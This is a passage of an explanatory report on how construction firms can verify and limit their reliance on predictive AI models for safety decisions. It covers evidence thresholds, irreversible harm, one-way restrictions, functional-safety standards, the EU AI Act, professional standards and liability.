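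Counting daily forecasts doesn't solve the problem. Ten excavations produce 3,000 forecasts in 300 days, but they all concern the same ten walls, and a wall that was sound on Tuesday will usually be sound on Wednesday. Firms could pool their records, though that would mix different soils, designs and standards of work.

A clean record reflects both the model and the sites' other safety controls, such as inspections, props and trigger levels. It is evidence that they worked together, so it can't justify removing those controls.

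Software updates can make the record obsolete. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), warns that retraining a model changes its behaviour in ways nobody can feasibly predict, and should be expected to introduce new errors. A vendor that releases a new version every month may never accumulate 3,000 cases with any one version. The model's confidence score is no substitute for that record. Adelard advises against treating such scores as probabilities or using them to calculate reliability.

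Engineers can test a model on thousands of simulated collapses, which is a good way to find its errors. But a model that predicts every simulated collapse can still miss the collapse of a real wall if the simulations left out the way that wall fails.

### What irreversibility adds

A firm can often wait and find out more before it decides, but the threshold rule treats the choice between acting and not acting as final. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why this matters when one of the choices is irreversible. In their example, planners who preserve a natural area can still develop it later, but if they develop it, they can't use anything they learn afterwards. Preserving it therefore has an extra value, now usually called option value, even for a planner who is indifferent to risk.

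The same reasoning applies to a demolition contractor who wants to cut through a beam. Nobody is inside the building, so only money is at stake. Cutting today saves £50,000 compared with a slower method, but there is a 2% chance that the beam carries a load missing from the drawings and that cutting it would cause £2m of damage. A £5,000 survey would show whether the beam carries such a load.

| Choice | Expected gain over the slower method |
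|---|---|
| Use the slower method | £0 |
| Cut today | £9,000 |
| Survey first, and cut only if the beam is clear | £44,000 |
| The same, but the survey finds only half of hidden loads | £24,000 |

Cutting today is worth more than the slower method, so a contractor who considered only those two choices would cut. Surveying first is worth £35,000 more than cutting today, or £15,000 more if the survey misses half of the hidden loads.

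Waiting has this value only if someone uses the time to learn something that could change the decision. If the contractor waits two days and looks at the same drawings again, the delay holds up the work for no benefit. The choice must also stay open in the meantime. Evacuating a crew keeps it open because they can return in the afternoon, but if they stay under a moving wall while an engineer thinks about it, the wall could fall on them before the engineer decides.

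### Where the point of no return lies

Irreversible harm isn't the same as severe harm. A flood that destroys a £10m tunnelling machine is severe, but the machine can be replaced. A worker's loss of a finger costs less but is permanent.

People can also easily overlook that a reversible action can cause irreversible harm. Someone can flip a switch back in a second, but an electric shock can kill in less time than that.

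| Task | What the team can still undo | What it cannot undo | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete pour | Concrete in the wrong place, by breaking it out | Deaths if the formwork gives way under the wet concrete | Before the first load arrives |
| Demolition cut | Very little once the cut is complete | A collapse, if the beam held up more than expected | Before cutting, with temporary props in place |
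| Heavy lift | A load just off the ground, by lowering it | Deaths under a dropped load or an overturned crane | During a trial lift of a few centimetres |
| Energising a circuit | The position of the switch | An electrocution | After a head count and before switching on |

The concrete pour is the hardest of these to classify. Missing reinforcement is easy to fix before the pour, expensive to fix once the concrete has hardened, and dangerous if nobody notices and people later occupy the building. A repairable defect can therefore lead to irreversible harm because the concrete hides it. Stopping the pour halfway can also cause damage, since the joint between old and new concrete may be weak. A warning from the model before the pour gives the team much better choices than the same warning an hour later.

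A firm can rely more on a model, and learn from its errors, on tasks where someone would notice a mistake and could correct it before anyone was hurt. On other tasks, someone has to check the model's output before the firm acts on it.

### The argument for one-way limits

Many safety rules for software allow it to make work more cautious but not less. For a predictive model, the argument has three premises:

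1. If the model wrongly lifts a restriction, the result may be a loss that nobody can repair.
2. Nobody can verify that the model makes this mistake rarely enough.
3. If the model wrongly adds a restriction, the cost is small.

It follows that a model may add a restriction by itself, but that lifting one requires evidence from somewhere else.

The first premise limits the rule to restrictions that protect people or prevent other irreversible harm. A firm can let a model with a good record lift a hold on spending once the cost forecast improves, because a mistake would cost only money.

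The second premise also applies to people. No engineer has a verified error rate of one in 1,000 for collapses, and some engineers are probably worse than the model. But the rule only requires evidence that can be right when the model is wrong, and a person who is less accurate than the model can still provide that. Suppose the model wrongly clears 10% of dangerous excavations and an inspector wrongly clears 20%. If their errors are independent and the crew enters only when both clear the excavation, adding the inspector reduces the share of dangerous excavations wrongly cleared from 10% to 2%.

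The third premise is the weakest, because false caution is sometimes expensive and occasionally dangerous.

### When false caution is expensive

A more sensitive model can protect fewer people because it raises more false alarms, and crews learn to ignore alarms that are often false. If a model detects 95% of dangerous conditions but crews obey only 60% of its alarms, it protects them in 57% of those conditions. If a less sensitive setting detects 80% and crews obey 95% of its alarms, it protects them in 76%.

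The cost of delays also adds up. In the excavation example, one unnecessary evacuation a week would cost £500,000 over 50 weeks. If the chance of a collapse was really 0.01% each time, the firm would have spent that money to avoid an expected loss of £50,000. The firm could probably have prevented more harm by spending the money on barriers or supervision. Lost time may also lead managers to schedule night work or overlapping trades, which creates new risks.

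Stopping can be dangerous. A retaining wall may keep moving until the next prop is in, and a crane that stops mid-lift leaves a load hanging over the site. Adelard makes a related point that human oversight works only if the operator can recognise the need to intervene and then reach a safe state. The restriction should therefore specify that state. For example, "clear the excavation and install the prop from above" is a much better instruction than "stop", and a crane should lower its load before it shuts down.

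A predictive model can be allowed to restrict work on its own if the team has agreed on a safe state in advance and false alarms are infrequent enough that people keep responding to them. Otherwise, the model should alert a person who can choose the safest response. Lowering the model's sensitivity may also be reasonable, but it loosens restrictions in every future case, so an engineer should first check which past events the new setting would have missed.

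### If the model is safer than current practice

A critic could object that these limits will lead to more deaths. If the model wrongly clears 10% of dangerous excavations and the inspector 20%, replacing the inspector with the model would halve the number of wrongly cleared excavations. A firm that insists on the inspector therefore seems to be keeping the worse method.

Using both, though, would reduce it by 90%, from 20% to 2%. The one-way rule already allows the model to close an excavation that the inspector has passed, so the firm gets most of the model's safety benefit without letting it reopen anything. The firm loses time and has to keep paying the inspector.

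The objection is much stronger when the check puts someone in danger. An inspector who walks under loose rock to confirm an all-clear may face more risk than the inspection removes. Adelard gives the example of AI that spares an operator exposure to radiation. It accepts that a system with some residual hazard may be justified if it prevents larger ones. A drone or a second instrument can often provide independent evidence without sending anyone in. If nothing can, the firm has to compare the total risk with and without the inspection.

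Checks can also be so expensive that a firm doesn't use the model at all. A slightly weaker limit could then save more lives than a strict one that nobody adopts. The best response is to use the model first for warnings, which need less evidence, while the firm measures how reliable the model's all-clears are.

How soon a firm can relax the limits depends on how many dangerous cases it can test. Showing that a model misses 5% of weld defects while inspectors miss 10% would take about 435 defective welds for the model and another 435 for the inspectors, or fewer if both examine the same welds. Manufacturers can make defective welds for such a test, but nobody can make real excavations collapse for one. The claim that a model is better than current practice is therefore hardest to verify where a mistake would do the most harm.

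### Reasonably practicable risk reduction

British safety engineers already have a way to weigh such costs against risk. HSE requires employers to reduce the risks from AI at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". The nuclear industry similarly requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under both standards, a firm should take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

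This is stricter than the threshold rule, under which a firm stops spending once the cost exceeds the benefit. If the firm will spend up to three times the expected benefit, the threshold for evacuating the excavation falls from 0.1% to 0.033%. The firm would then need about 9,000 event-free cases to verify that a cleared excavation was below the threshold. No fixed ratio counts as grossly disproportionate, and the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* acknowledges that nuclear firms sometimes find these concepts hard to demonstrate in practice.

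The same test applies to the decision to use a model at all. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) expects firms to compare the AI with other options over the system's lifetime. Adelard points out that limiting a system's outputs to a safe range isn't enough, because a random number generator with the same limits would be just as safe. The firm must also show that the AI does the job better than a simpler method, such as a straight-line forecast of wall movement.

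### Independent layers of protection

Engineers usually rely on several safeguards to prevent a catastrophe, so that all of them must fail before anyone is hurt. If each of three safeguards fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000.

If the layers share a cause of failure, the combined failure rate can be much higher than this calculation gives. Suppose that 1% of the time a damaged cable disables all three layers. The combined rate is then about 1.1%, or 11 times as high, and a fourth layer on the same cable would hardly lower it. A forecast and an alarm that use the same inclinometer can fail together in this way, whereas the buckling steel at Nicoll Highway was visible without any instrument.

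A second AI model may not help as much as it seems to. Adelard says that small differences in training have unpredictable effects, and that models can share larger causes of failure, such as incorrect training data or incomplete requirements. Two models trained on the same hundred stable excavations may both have learned nothing about collapses. A physical barrier, a different type of instrument or an inspection is less likely to fail for the same reasons as the first model.

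A predictive model can be a useful extra layer of protection if the other safeguards would still work without it. It becomes a problem when the firm removes an older safeguard to pay for the model, or when people stop maintaining the older safeguards because the model seems to make them unnecessary.

### Failure rates in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a machine when someone opens its guard. It divides those functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that a site needs no more than once a year, each level sets a maximum probability that the function fails when needed. The last column repeats the 0.1% calculation for each maximum.

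| Level | Probability of failure must be below | Tests without a failure for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

For functions that operate more often or continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. Even SIL 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours, and showing this through operation alone would take 34 years without a failure.

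Engineers meet these limits by specifying what the system must do, designing it to that specification and reviewing each step. The tests then confirm a design they already have reasons to trust. A trained model has no such specification for each possible input. Adelard therefore concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, and that firms will have to justify the system around it instead.

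For many construction models, no one would claim a safety integrity level (SIL). The draft of the new edition published by BSI, the British standards body, excludes systems that can make the risk tolerable on their own with a performance below SIL 1. A model that catches 80% of dangerous conditions doesn't reach SIL 1. It may still be well worth having as an additional warning, but a firm shouldn't rely on it in place of a safety function that reaches SIL 1.

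### Where the AI standards stand

ISO/IEC (2024) made the first broad attempt to fit AI into functional safety in a technical report, TR 5469. Some existing standards explicitly forbid AI in safety functions, and the report offers a way to sort AI systems by technology and by use. Its technology classes are:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the AI under existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary safety.
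- **Class III:** no known combination of methods achieves it.

ISO/IEC expects deep-learning models to fall more often into Class II or III. The usage levels run from A, for AI within a safety function, to D, for AI that cannot affect one. Level C includes AI that further reduces risk and whose failure isn't critical. A model that can only add restrictions while the ordinary safeguards remain in place seems to fit level C. If the model can also reopen an excavation or unlock a crane, it looks more like A1, the level for automated decisions within a safety function.

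The binding requirements are still unfinished. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) records that voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), and the 2010 edition remains current until then. IEC says the new edition will revise the annex on "proven in use" evidence, which matters because vendors often cite the number of sites already using their software.

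BSI's draft covers Class I software, and Class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't list Class III software as covered, although the draft's safety levels can still apply to the hardware that runs such software. According to the German standards body DIN, TS 22440 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safeguards around AI, and for AI that helps to design safety functions. Its third part, which contains examples, was a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute. A buyer whose vendor says that a neural network "complies with IEC 61508" should ask which edition the vendor means, which class the software is in, and whether the claim covers the model or only the hardware it runs on.

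HSE has also studied AI in process safety, which deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants such as refineries. The research, "Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety Applications", was supported by the AI Security Institute and examined how AI interacts with safety at major-hazard sites. HSE's description of it includes no findings, so it doesn't yet give firms a tested limit on reliance that they could adopt.

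### The nuclear regulators' sandbox

Britain's nuclear regulators use a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and firms work through a proposed system before anyone applies to use it. *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) describes the first one, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ran with the Environment Agency. ONR (2026) published the findings of a second, seven-month project in May, but they are not a formal regulatory position.

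In one of the proposals, Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station want AI to sort radiographs of welds into cleared welds and welds with unacceptable defects. A radiographer would review all the unacceptable ones but only a sample of the rest, so the software would lift a restriction on most cleared welds without a human check.

The target is a 90% probability of detecting a serious defect, with 95% confidence, which ONR says is the current industry standard. A developer could demonstrate this if the software detects 29 out of 29 defects, or 45 out of 46. That is a far easier test than 3,000 excavations, but software can meet the target and still miss one serious defect in ten. If one weld in 100 has a serious defect and the software detects 90% of them, about one cleared weld in 1,000 will hide a defect. A radiographer who reviews 5% of the cleared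 images would come across only about one hidden defect for every 20,000 welds the software clears.

The proposal therefore depends on other layers of protection to catch or contain a bad weld. The images used for training and testing all show defects, so the developers can't use them to measure how often the software would reject a sound weld. They will need that figure to know whether the system saves any work. The project roughly estimates the benefit at £20m for a typical new power station.

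Another proposal would use AI to identify particular items of radioactive waste. People currently do this without sending any waste to the wrong place, while the software detects about 80% of the items. A separate gamma detector would check the items the AI identifies. A second check like this helps only if it covers the error that would cause harm. The detector would guard well against wrong identifications, but if it checks only the items the AI identifies, it won't find the ones the AI missed.

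ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals couldn't fit existing regulation, but any real system would need a separate assessment. It suggests starting with stricter controls while the AI's reliability is uncertain, and removing those that later prove unnecessary. Progress from trials to important safety functions has been cautious. In 2024, ONR reported that no civil nuclear site in Britain was using AI to deliver a critical safety or security function, and in 2026 it still reported only limited operational use.

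### A ladder of permitted reliance

A construction firm can take the same gradual approach by deciding what each model may do and what evidence the firm needs before allowing it. The table gives an example for a model that forecasts the movement of retaining walls.

| What the model may do | Example | Evidence the firm needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Show the forecast beside the instrument readings | A record of past forecasts and results, including the typical error |
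| Rank | Choose which of 20 walls an engineer visits first | Better results than a simple rule, such as visiting the fastest-moving wall first, on sites outside the training data |
| Add a restriction | Close an excavation until someone checks it | A catch rate on known dangerous cases, a false-alarm rate that crews will tolerate, and an agreed safe state |
| Lift a restriction with independent evidence | Support an engineer's decision to reopen the excavation | A count of dangerous cases that the model wrongly cleared, evidence that would fail for different reasons, and a person who meets the conditions for human control |
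| Act alone | Reopen the excavation without anyone's approval | A verified failure rate below the threshold for that harm, or physical limits that make every possible output safe |

Adelard uses a similar scale with four levels: information, advice, limited control and full autonomy. That scale measures how much the system does by itself, so software that locks a crane and software that unlocks it could both count as limited control. They belong on different steps here because unlocking a crane by mistake can kill someone, while locking it by mistake usually delays work by an hour.

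Ranking can also lift a restriction without anyone deciding to lift it. If the engineer has time for only five walls and stops visiting the other 15, the ranking has in effect cancelled those walls' inspections. Requiring a minimum number of visits to every wall prevents this, and the same kind of rule works when a firm ranks whole projects.

The fourth step doesn't require 3,000 clean cases, because the decision doesn't depend on the model alone. Suppose the model predicts that a wall has stabilised after a stop. An engineer could reopen the excavation if manual survey readings agree, the props show no damage and someone has explained the original movement. A more confident forecast doesn't make up for missing survey readings.

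A model can reasonably act without human approval where mistakes have minor consequences or physical limits prevent harm, as with a robot working in an enclosure that nobody can enter. A model could reorder bricks on its own after a few months of good forecasts. A single construction firm is unlikely to collect enough evidence to justify letting a model reopen deep excavations on its own, and better forecasting software won't change the number of cases needed to verify a one-in-1,000 risk.

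Engineers may also have to reduce their reliance on a model. ONR expects firms to reassess a system when they transfer it to a new use, and to check whether changes in equipment or data have invalidated earlier evidence. If a contractor moves its model from clay to rock or installs a new version, engineers should stop counting its all-clears as evidence until they have tested it again. The model can keep adding restrictions in the meantime, provided someone monitors the false-alarm rate.

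## Legal duties, professional standards and a firm's own rules on use

If a firm uses a model to help decide whether to reopen an excavation and the wall collapses, responsibility stays mainly with those who would have had it without the software. The employer is responsible for the safety of the work, and the engineer or surveyor for professional advice. The model itself cannot be sued or prosecuted. In a small Canadian case in 2024, Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares, but the tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay.

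### Employers in Britain and the United States

Most of the safety law that HSE enforces comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Act sets goals without prescribing methods, so it applies to AI without amendment. HSE holds whoever creates a risk legally responsible for controlling it. The risk assessment for an AI system should also address cyber security, including, for an excavation monitor, the possibility that someone could change a trigger level remotely. HSE plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how existing law applies to AI.

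A risk assessment is most useful if it covers one use of the software, because a wrong forecast does much less harm in a cost report than at the entrance to an excavation. For the excavation, it would cover ground movements the software misses, false alarms, failed sensors and engineers who gradually stop inspecting the excavation wall. In a British prosecution, the employer has to prove that it did what was reasonably practicable. Evidence that the software gave no warning won't help much unless the firm can also show why it trusted the software and what other precautions it took.

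American employers similarly must protect workers from recognised hazards under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, and they cannot delegate that duty to a vendor or an automated tool, according to *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis. If a system fails to flag an unusual hazard, such as a crane working in a warehouse, the missing alert does not excuse the employer.

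Some rules also set minimum inspection requirements that apply whatever a model forecasts. In the United States, a competent person must inspect an excavation every day before work starts and after every rainstorm. British regulations require an inspection of a supported excavation at the start of each shift.

### Which tools are high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on systems that count as "high-risk", a legal category that depends on what a system is for. Construction firms are most likely to encounter it in tools that manage workers and in safety components of infrastructure or machinery. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives draft examples for worker management, and *Critical Infrastructure*, its companion page, does the same for roads and utilities. Applied to construction, the examples and the Act suggest these classifications:

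| Tool | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost forecaster | Not high-risk | It has no safety function and doesn't evaluate people |
| Ranking of projects by injury risk | Probably not high-risk | It scores sites, not workers |
| Software that assigns shifts using each worker's safety record | High-risk | It allocates work according to individual behaviour |
| Detection of heavy loads on a weak road bridge | High-risk | It helps prevent a collapse on a road in use |
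| Monitor for a temporary excavation | Usually not high-risk | The excavation isn't part of an operating road or utility |
| Automatic braking on an excavator | Separate machinery rules | The EU moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime in 2026 |

*Recital 57* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) treats AI used to manage workers as high-risk because it can affect their careers, livelihoods and rights. One of the Commission's examples is a scheduler that gives the most important shifts to workers with the best punctuality and ratings. A construction scheduler might instead use records of near misses and missing helmets. Such a tool can still be high-risk even if a manager makes the final decision, according to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026).

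Minor tasks, such as compiling attendance records, can be exempt, but Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the exemptions do not apply if the system profiles individuals. A contractor that added a score for each supervisor to its project ranking could therefore turn an ordinary planning tool into a high-risk system. Automated management tools are already common. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2025), in *AI at Work*, cite an OECD survey in which over 70% of managers said their firms used at least one to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees.

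The infrastructure category is narrower. It covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. To qualify, a tool must be a safety component and also meet the other conditions, a test that McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls a "narrow gateway". An excavation monitor could qualify if its software also protected traffic on a bridge beside the dig.

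The Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It counts the bridge system as high-risk, even though it describes the system as an addition that nobody needs for managing the bridge. Yet it excludes predictive maintenance, partly because that is only one safeguard among several. It treats software that detects anomalies in an electricity grid as high-risk if the software supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown, but not if it flags anomalies for a human operator to check. An operator who checks an anomaly may well be deciding whether to shut something down, so the same software could fit both descriptions.

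These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, which Addleshaw Goddard notes are not binding. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and changed the definition of a safety component. It now includes any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, and any component whose failure endangers them. A tool that only gives warnings seems to fit that definition if its vendor sells it as a way to prevent collapses. A firm with a borderline tool should record why it chose its classification and check that choice again when the guidelines are final.

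The categories are also only loosely related to physical danger. Software that ranks bricklayers for Saturday shifts can carry more duties under the Act than software that helps decide whether five people may enter a deep excavation. A firm therefore shouldn't treat a "not high-risk" classification as evidence that a tool is safe.

### Human oversight and the postponed dates

For a high-risk system, Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the contractor, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The contractor must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and inform workers before using it at their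 workplace.

These duties resemble the conditions for human control described earlier. However, the Act does not explicitly require evidence independent of the model, and the engineer looking at an amber square had no such evidence.

The July amendment postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Applies from | Duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on emotion recognition at work, with limited exceptions |
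| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for worker management and critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for safety components of products such as lifts; equivalent requirements for machinery are due by the same date |

The amendment also softened the duty to train staff. Firms previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they must take measures to support that understanding (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

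Systems already on the market before the high-risk duties apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A contractor could therefore buy a worker-monitoring tool in 2028 that never has to meet the new requirements, because the vendor sold the first copy in 2027. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Private buyers can still require the oversight features by contract, and safety and data protection law still apply.

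### The surveyors' standard

Chartered surveyors have much more detailed duties. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the professional standard that RICS has applied worldwide since 9 March 2026. The standard covers any AI output with a "material impact" on a surveying service, such as a summary that the surveyor relies on in a report. A recommendation about which part of a building to inspect also counts, even though a surveyor does the inspecting. By the same reasoning, a model that selects which sites a safety adviser visits has a material impact on safety.

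Before buying such a system, a firm must ask the vendor in writing about the training data, legal compliance, environmental impact and liability, among other things. It must record any missing answers as risks and document how far it has tested the system. The minimum list of questions does not cover the accuracy of the system's past outputs. A contractor that copies the list should also ask for forecasts that were saved before the outcomes were known, including the misses and false alarms.

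The surveyor must then decide whether each output is reliable enough and put the decision in writing. The record must cover the assumptions, any concerns and the reasons for them, whether anything could reduce those concerns, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. For a forecast of the cost of refurbishing a hospital, the main concern might be that the model had learned from only five hospitals. Comparing the forecast with two contractors' prices would reduce that concern. The surveyor might conclude that the figure is good enough for an early budget but not for a fixed-price bid. A qualified, named surveyor must prepare the written decision or supervise its preparation, and accept responsibility for using the output.

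Writing this for each of 10,000 automated outputs would be impractical, so the standard requires regular random samples instead, but it doesn't set a sample size. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, and a firm would need to check 149 for a 95% chance. Sampling suits a large batch of cost items, where the firm can later correct errors it missed, but not decisions to let crews into excavations, where one wrong output outside the sample could kill someone.

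Under the RICS standard, surveyors must tell clients in writing, before the work begins, when and why they will use AI. The contract must explain how clients can seek redress and whether they can opt out. Firms must keep a register of their AI systems with the next review date for each, and review their register of AI risks at least quarterly. RICS can take the standard into account in disciplinary proceedings, and expects that courts probably will too.

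The main weakness is that a written decision can become as routine as a signature. A surveyor with 40 forms to complete by Friday may paste the same concerns into each one.

Engineering bodies have relied more on general duties of competence and responsibility. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy in 2024 that AI cannot be accountable for engineering work or replace a professional engineer's judgement. The US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids members to sign plans prepared outside their direction and control. In 2024, its ethics board considered a case in which an engineer gave only a cursory review to AI-generated design documents that lacked required safety features. The board objected only to how the engineer had used the tool.

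In Britain, the Institution of Civil Engineers and the Engineering Council, which oversees professional registration, require engineers to work within their competence and protect the public. Their codes apply to an engineer who relies on a forecast, but have no equivalent of RICS's requirements for a written decision on reliability and for random sampling. An engineering firm could adopt both voluntarily, which would give its engineers a record of why they relied on a forecast.

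### How warnings become evidence

Safety software records what it warned about and when, and lawyers will ask for those records after an accident. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a tool that repeatedly identifies one work zone as high-risk for falls. If the company adds no further controls and someone falls, the injured worker can argue that the company knew about the hazard and tolerated it. Some US states allow punitive damages in such cases, which Morgan Lewis says can reach tens of millions of dollars. Knowing about a hazard can also raise the penalty from OSHA, whose maximum in 2025 was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful one.

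Ignoring a warning can therefore count against a firm, but not having received one does not excuse it. The British Safety Council's *The impact of AI on health and safety prosecutions and sentencing* describes a similar problem in Britain, where a company whose data pointed to a certain type of accident will find it harder to argue that the accident was unforeseeable than if it had never collected the data.

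A firm that decides not to buy the software may also face legal risk. Mondaq's *Is AI Raising The Bar On Your WHS Obligations?* argues that as AI safety controls become common in Australia, failing to use one could eventually breach an employer's duty. For example, after a serious accident with a shuttle car in a coal mine, the Queensland regulator asked mines to evaluate AI or infrared cameras. British law, like Australian law, requires employers to do what is "reasonably practicable", so the same argument could apply there.

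These are arguments that lawyers predict someone might make, not court rulings, and law firms that advise on AI have a reason to stress the risk. A long list of warnings doesn't prove that a firm was careless, since most warnings of rare events are false alarms. But the firm would need to show how it responded to them, such as with a half-day inspection after each one.

That is impossible if there are too many warnings. The supervisor with 300 alerts a shift had to leave 276 unchecked, which would come to 69,000 over a year of 250 shifts. Lowering the system's sensitivity would help, but Morgan Lewis warns that lawyers may call this "willful blindness" if nobody recorded the reasons. A good record would show which past events the new setting would have missed, what other controls cover those hazards, and who approved the change. A firm that uses a tool only on its flagship projects should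 likewise record why it chose them and when it will decide about the others.

Routinely deleting the logs is a poor solution because it can look like destroying evidence. After a serious accident, the firm should immediately preserve the alerts, the settings and the version of the model. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems is also shorter than the time limit for an injury claim, which in Britain is usually three years.

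### Contracts and insurance

Standard construction contracts often do not specify who pays when software fails. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the American Institute of Architects' forms have no provisions on liability for AI. In the article's hypothetical example, a driverless hauler hits a worker after a sensor fault. The worker sues the contractor and the owner, the manufacturer points to its disclaimers and blames the site's traffic plan, and the insurers refuse to pay.

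Vendors often limit their liability to a small multiple of the subscription fee. If the limit is one year's fees, a contractor that pays £30,000 a year and loses £2m can recover only 1.5% of its loss. Mondaq recommends a limit based on what the project could lose. It also recommends clauses on who chose the tool, who may operate it, when a person must review its output, and who pays for software failures, bad data or misuse. For a predictive model, it makes sense to add clauses requiring advance notice of each new version and letting the contractor keep the old one until it has tested the replacement.

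An indemnity is worth only what the vendor can pay, and a start-up with £500,000 in the bank can't cover a £2m claim. The employer also still has a duty to keep people safe, whatever the contract says about who pays.

Insurance may not cover a firm's use of predictive AI. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI became available for standard US general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability that applies to almost any use of AI. This broader exclusion might apply to an older kind of predictive model even if the generative AI exclusions do not. A firm should therefore describe each tool to its insurer and ask for a written answer on whether the policy covers it.

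### Limits on data about workers

Cameras, location tags and fatigue monitors collect a great deal of personal data, while cost forecasting needs hardly any. In the UK, an employer may process only the personal data it needs. It must also carry out a data protection impact assessment where the use of AI carries significant risk for individuals, as Mondaq's *AI In The Workplace* explains. Covert monitoring can lead to claims of constructive dismissal, in which an employee resigns because of the employer's conduct.

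US law on biometric data varies by state. Illinois requires written notice and consent before a company collects biometric data such as face scans. Damages are $1,000 per person for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so a contractor that scanned 200 workers' faces without consent could owe between $200,000 and $1m. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns against telling workers that a system is only for safety and then using it for discipline. Unions may argue that the employer has to bargain over the monitoring.

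A firm that breaks the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work can be fined up to €35m or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission's draft guidelines treat fatigue and pain as physical states rather than emotions (SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*). A camera that detects drowsiness in a crane operator would therefore not break the ban, but one that tries to detect anger probably would. The fatigue camera could still be high-risk under the Act if the firm uses it to evaluate the operator.

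Yusifli criticises the Act for treating workplace AI largely as a product safety issue, which does little about the unequal power of employers and workers. A labourer who dislikes a tracking tag may have no real choice about wearing it. The simplest protection is to collect less data. A proximity alarm needs to detect a person behind the excavator but doesn't need to identify them. A firm can also keep a log of each alert's time, place and response for several years while deleting ordinary footage after a few days. This preserves most of the evidence about the hazard without building a file on each worker.

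### A rule for three tools

A firm can combine these duties with the ladder of permitted reliance in a short written rule for each tool. The table gives an example.

| | Cost forecaster | Project injury ranking | Excavation monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Challenge the team's estimate and help set the contingency | Choose where to send extra safety visits | Show forecasts and close the excavation until an engineer checks it |
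| Forbidden | Delete a safety risk from the register | Cancel a required inspection, or score workers | Reopen the excavation, or overrule a measured trigger |
| Decision owner | Project director | Head of safety | Named geotechnical engineer |
| Test before reliance | 30 finished projects outside the training data | A year of scores, compared with a ranking by hours worked | Past readings and planted faults, then a trial beside the existing monitoring |
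| Review | Every six months | Every three months | Weekly, and after any change in ground, sensors or software |
| Suspend if | Fewer than 20 of 30 final costs are within the 80th-percentile forecast | It does no better than hours worked | Readings leave the forecast range, data stops arriving, or the version changes |
| Fallback | Similar past projects and the team's own estimate | Visits based on hours worked and planned tasks | Manual readings and the original trigger levels |

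The test for the cost forecaster uses finished projects because waiting for new ones could take years. The software should receive only the information that the team had at the start of each project. If its 80th-percentile forecasts are well calibrated, about 24 of the 30 projects should have cost no more than forecast. With a well-calibrated model, there is only about a 3% chance that fewer than 20 would, so such a result is a good reason to suspend the software.

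For the injury ranking, suppose a contractor with 6,000 workers has 60 recordable injuries in a year. The 20% of projects that the software scored highest had 45 of them, and the 20% with the most hours worked had 36. Both groups include the same 30 injuries, so the software caught 15 that the ranking by hours missed, and it missed 6 that the ranking by hours caught. If the two rankings were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. The result is promising but not conclusive, so the contractor could reasonably extend the trial before paying for a long contract.

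In a silent trial, the software runs but nobody acts on its output, so its warnings cannot change the outcomes they predict. But the trial also creates a record of warnings that the firm ignored. The firm can reduce this problem by first testing the software on last year's data, since nobody can act on a warning about a past week. Before a live trial, the firm should record that the scores are unproven, that all existing inspections will continue, and when the trial will end.

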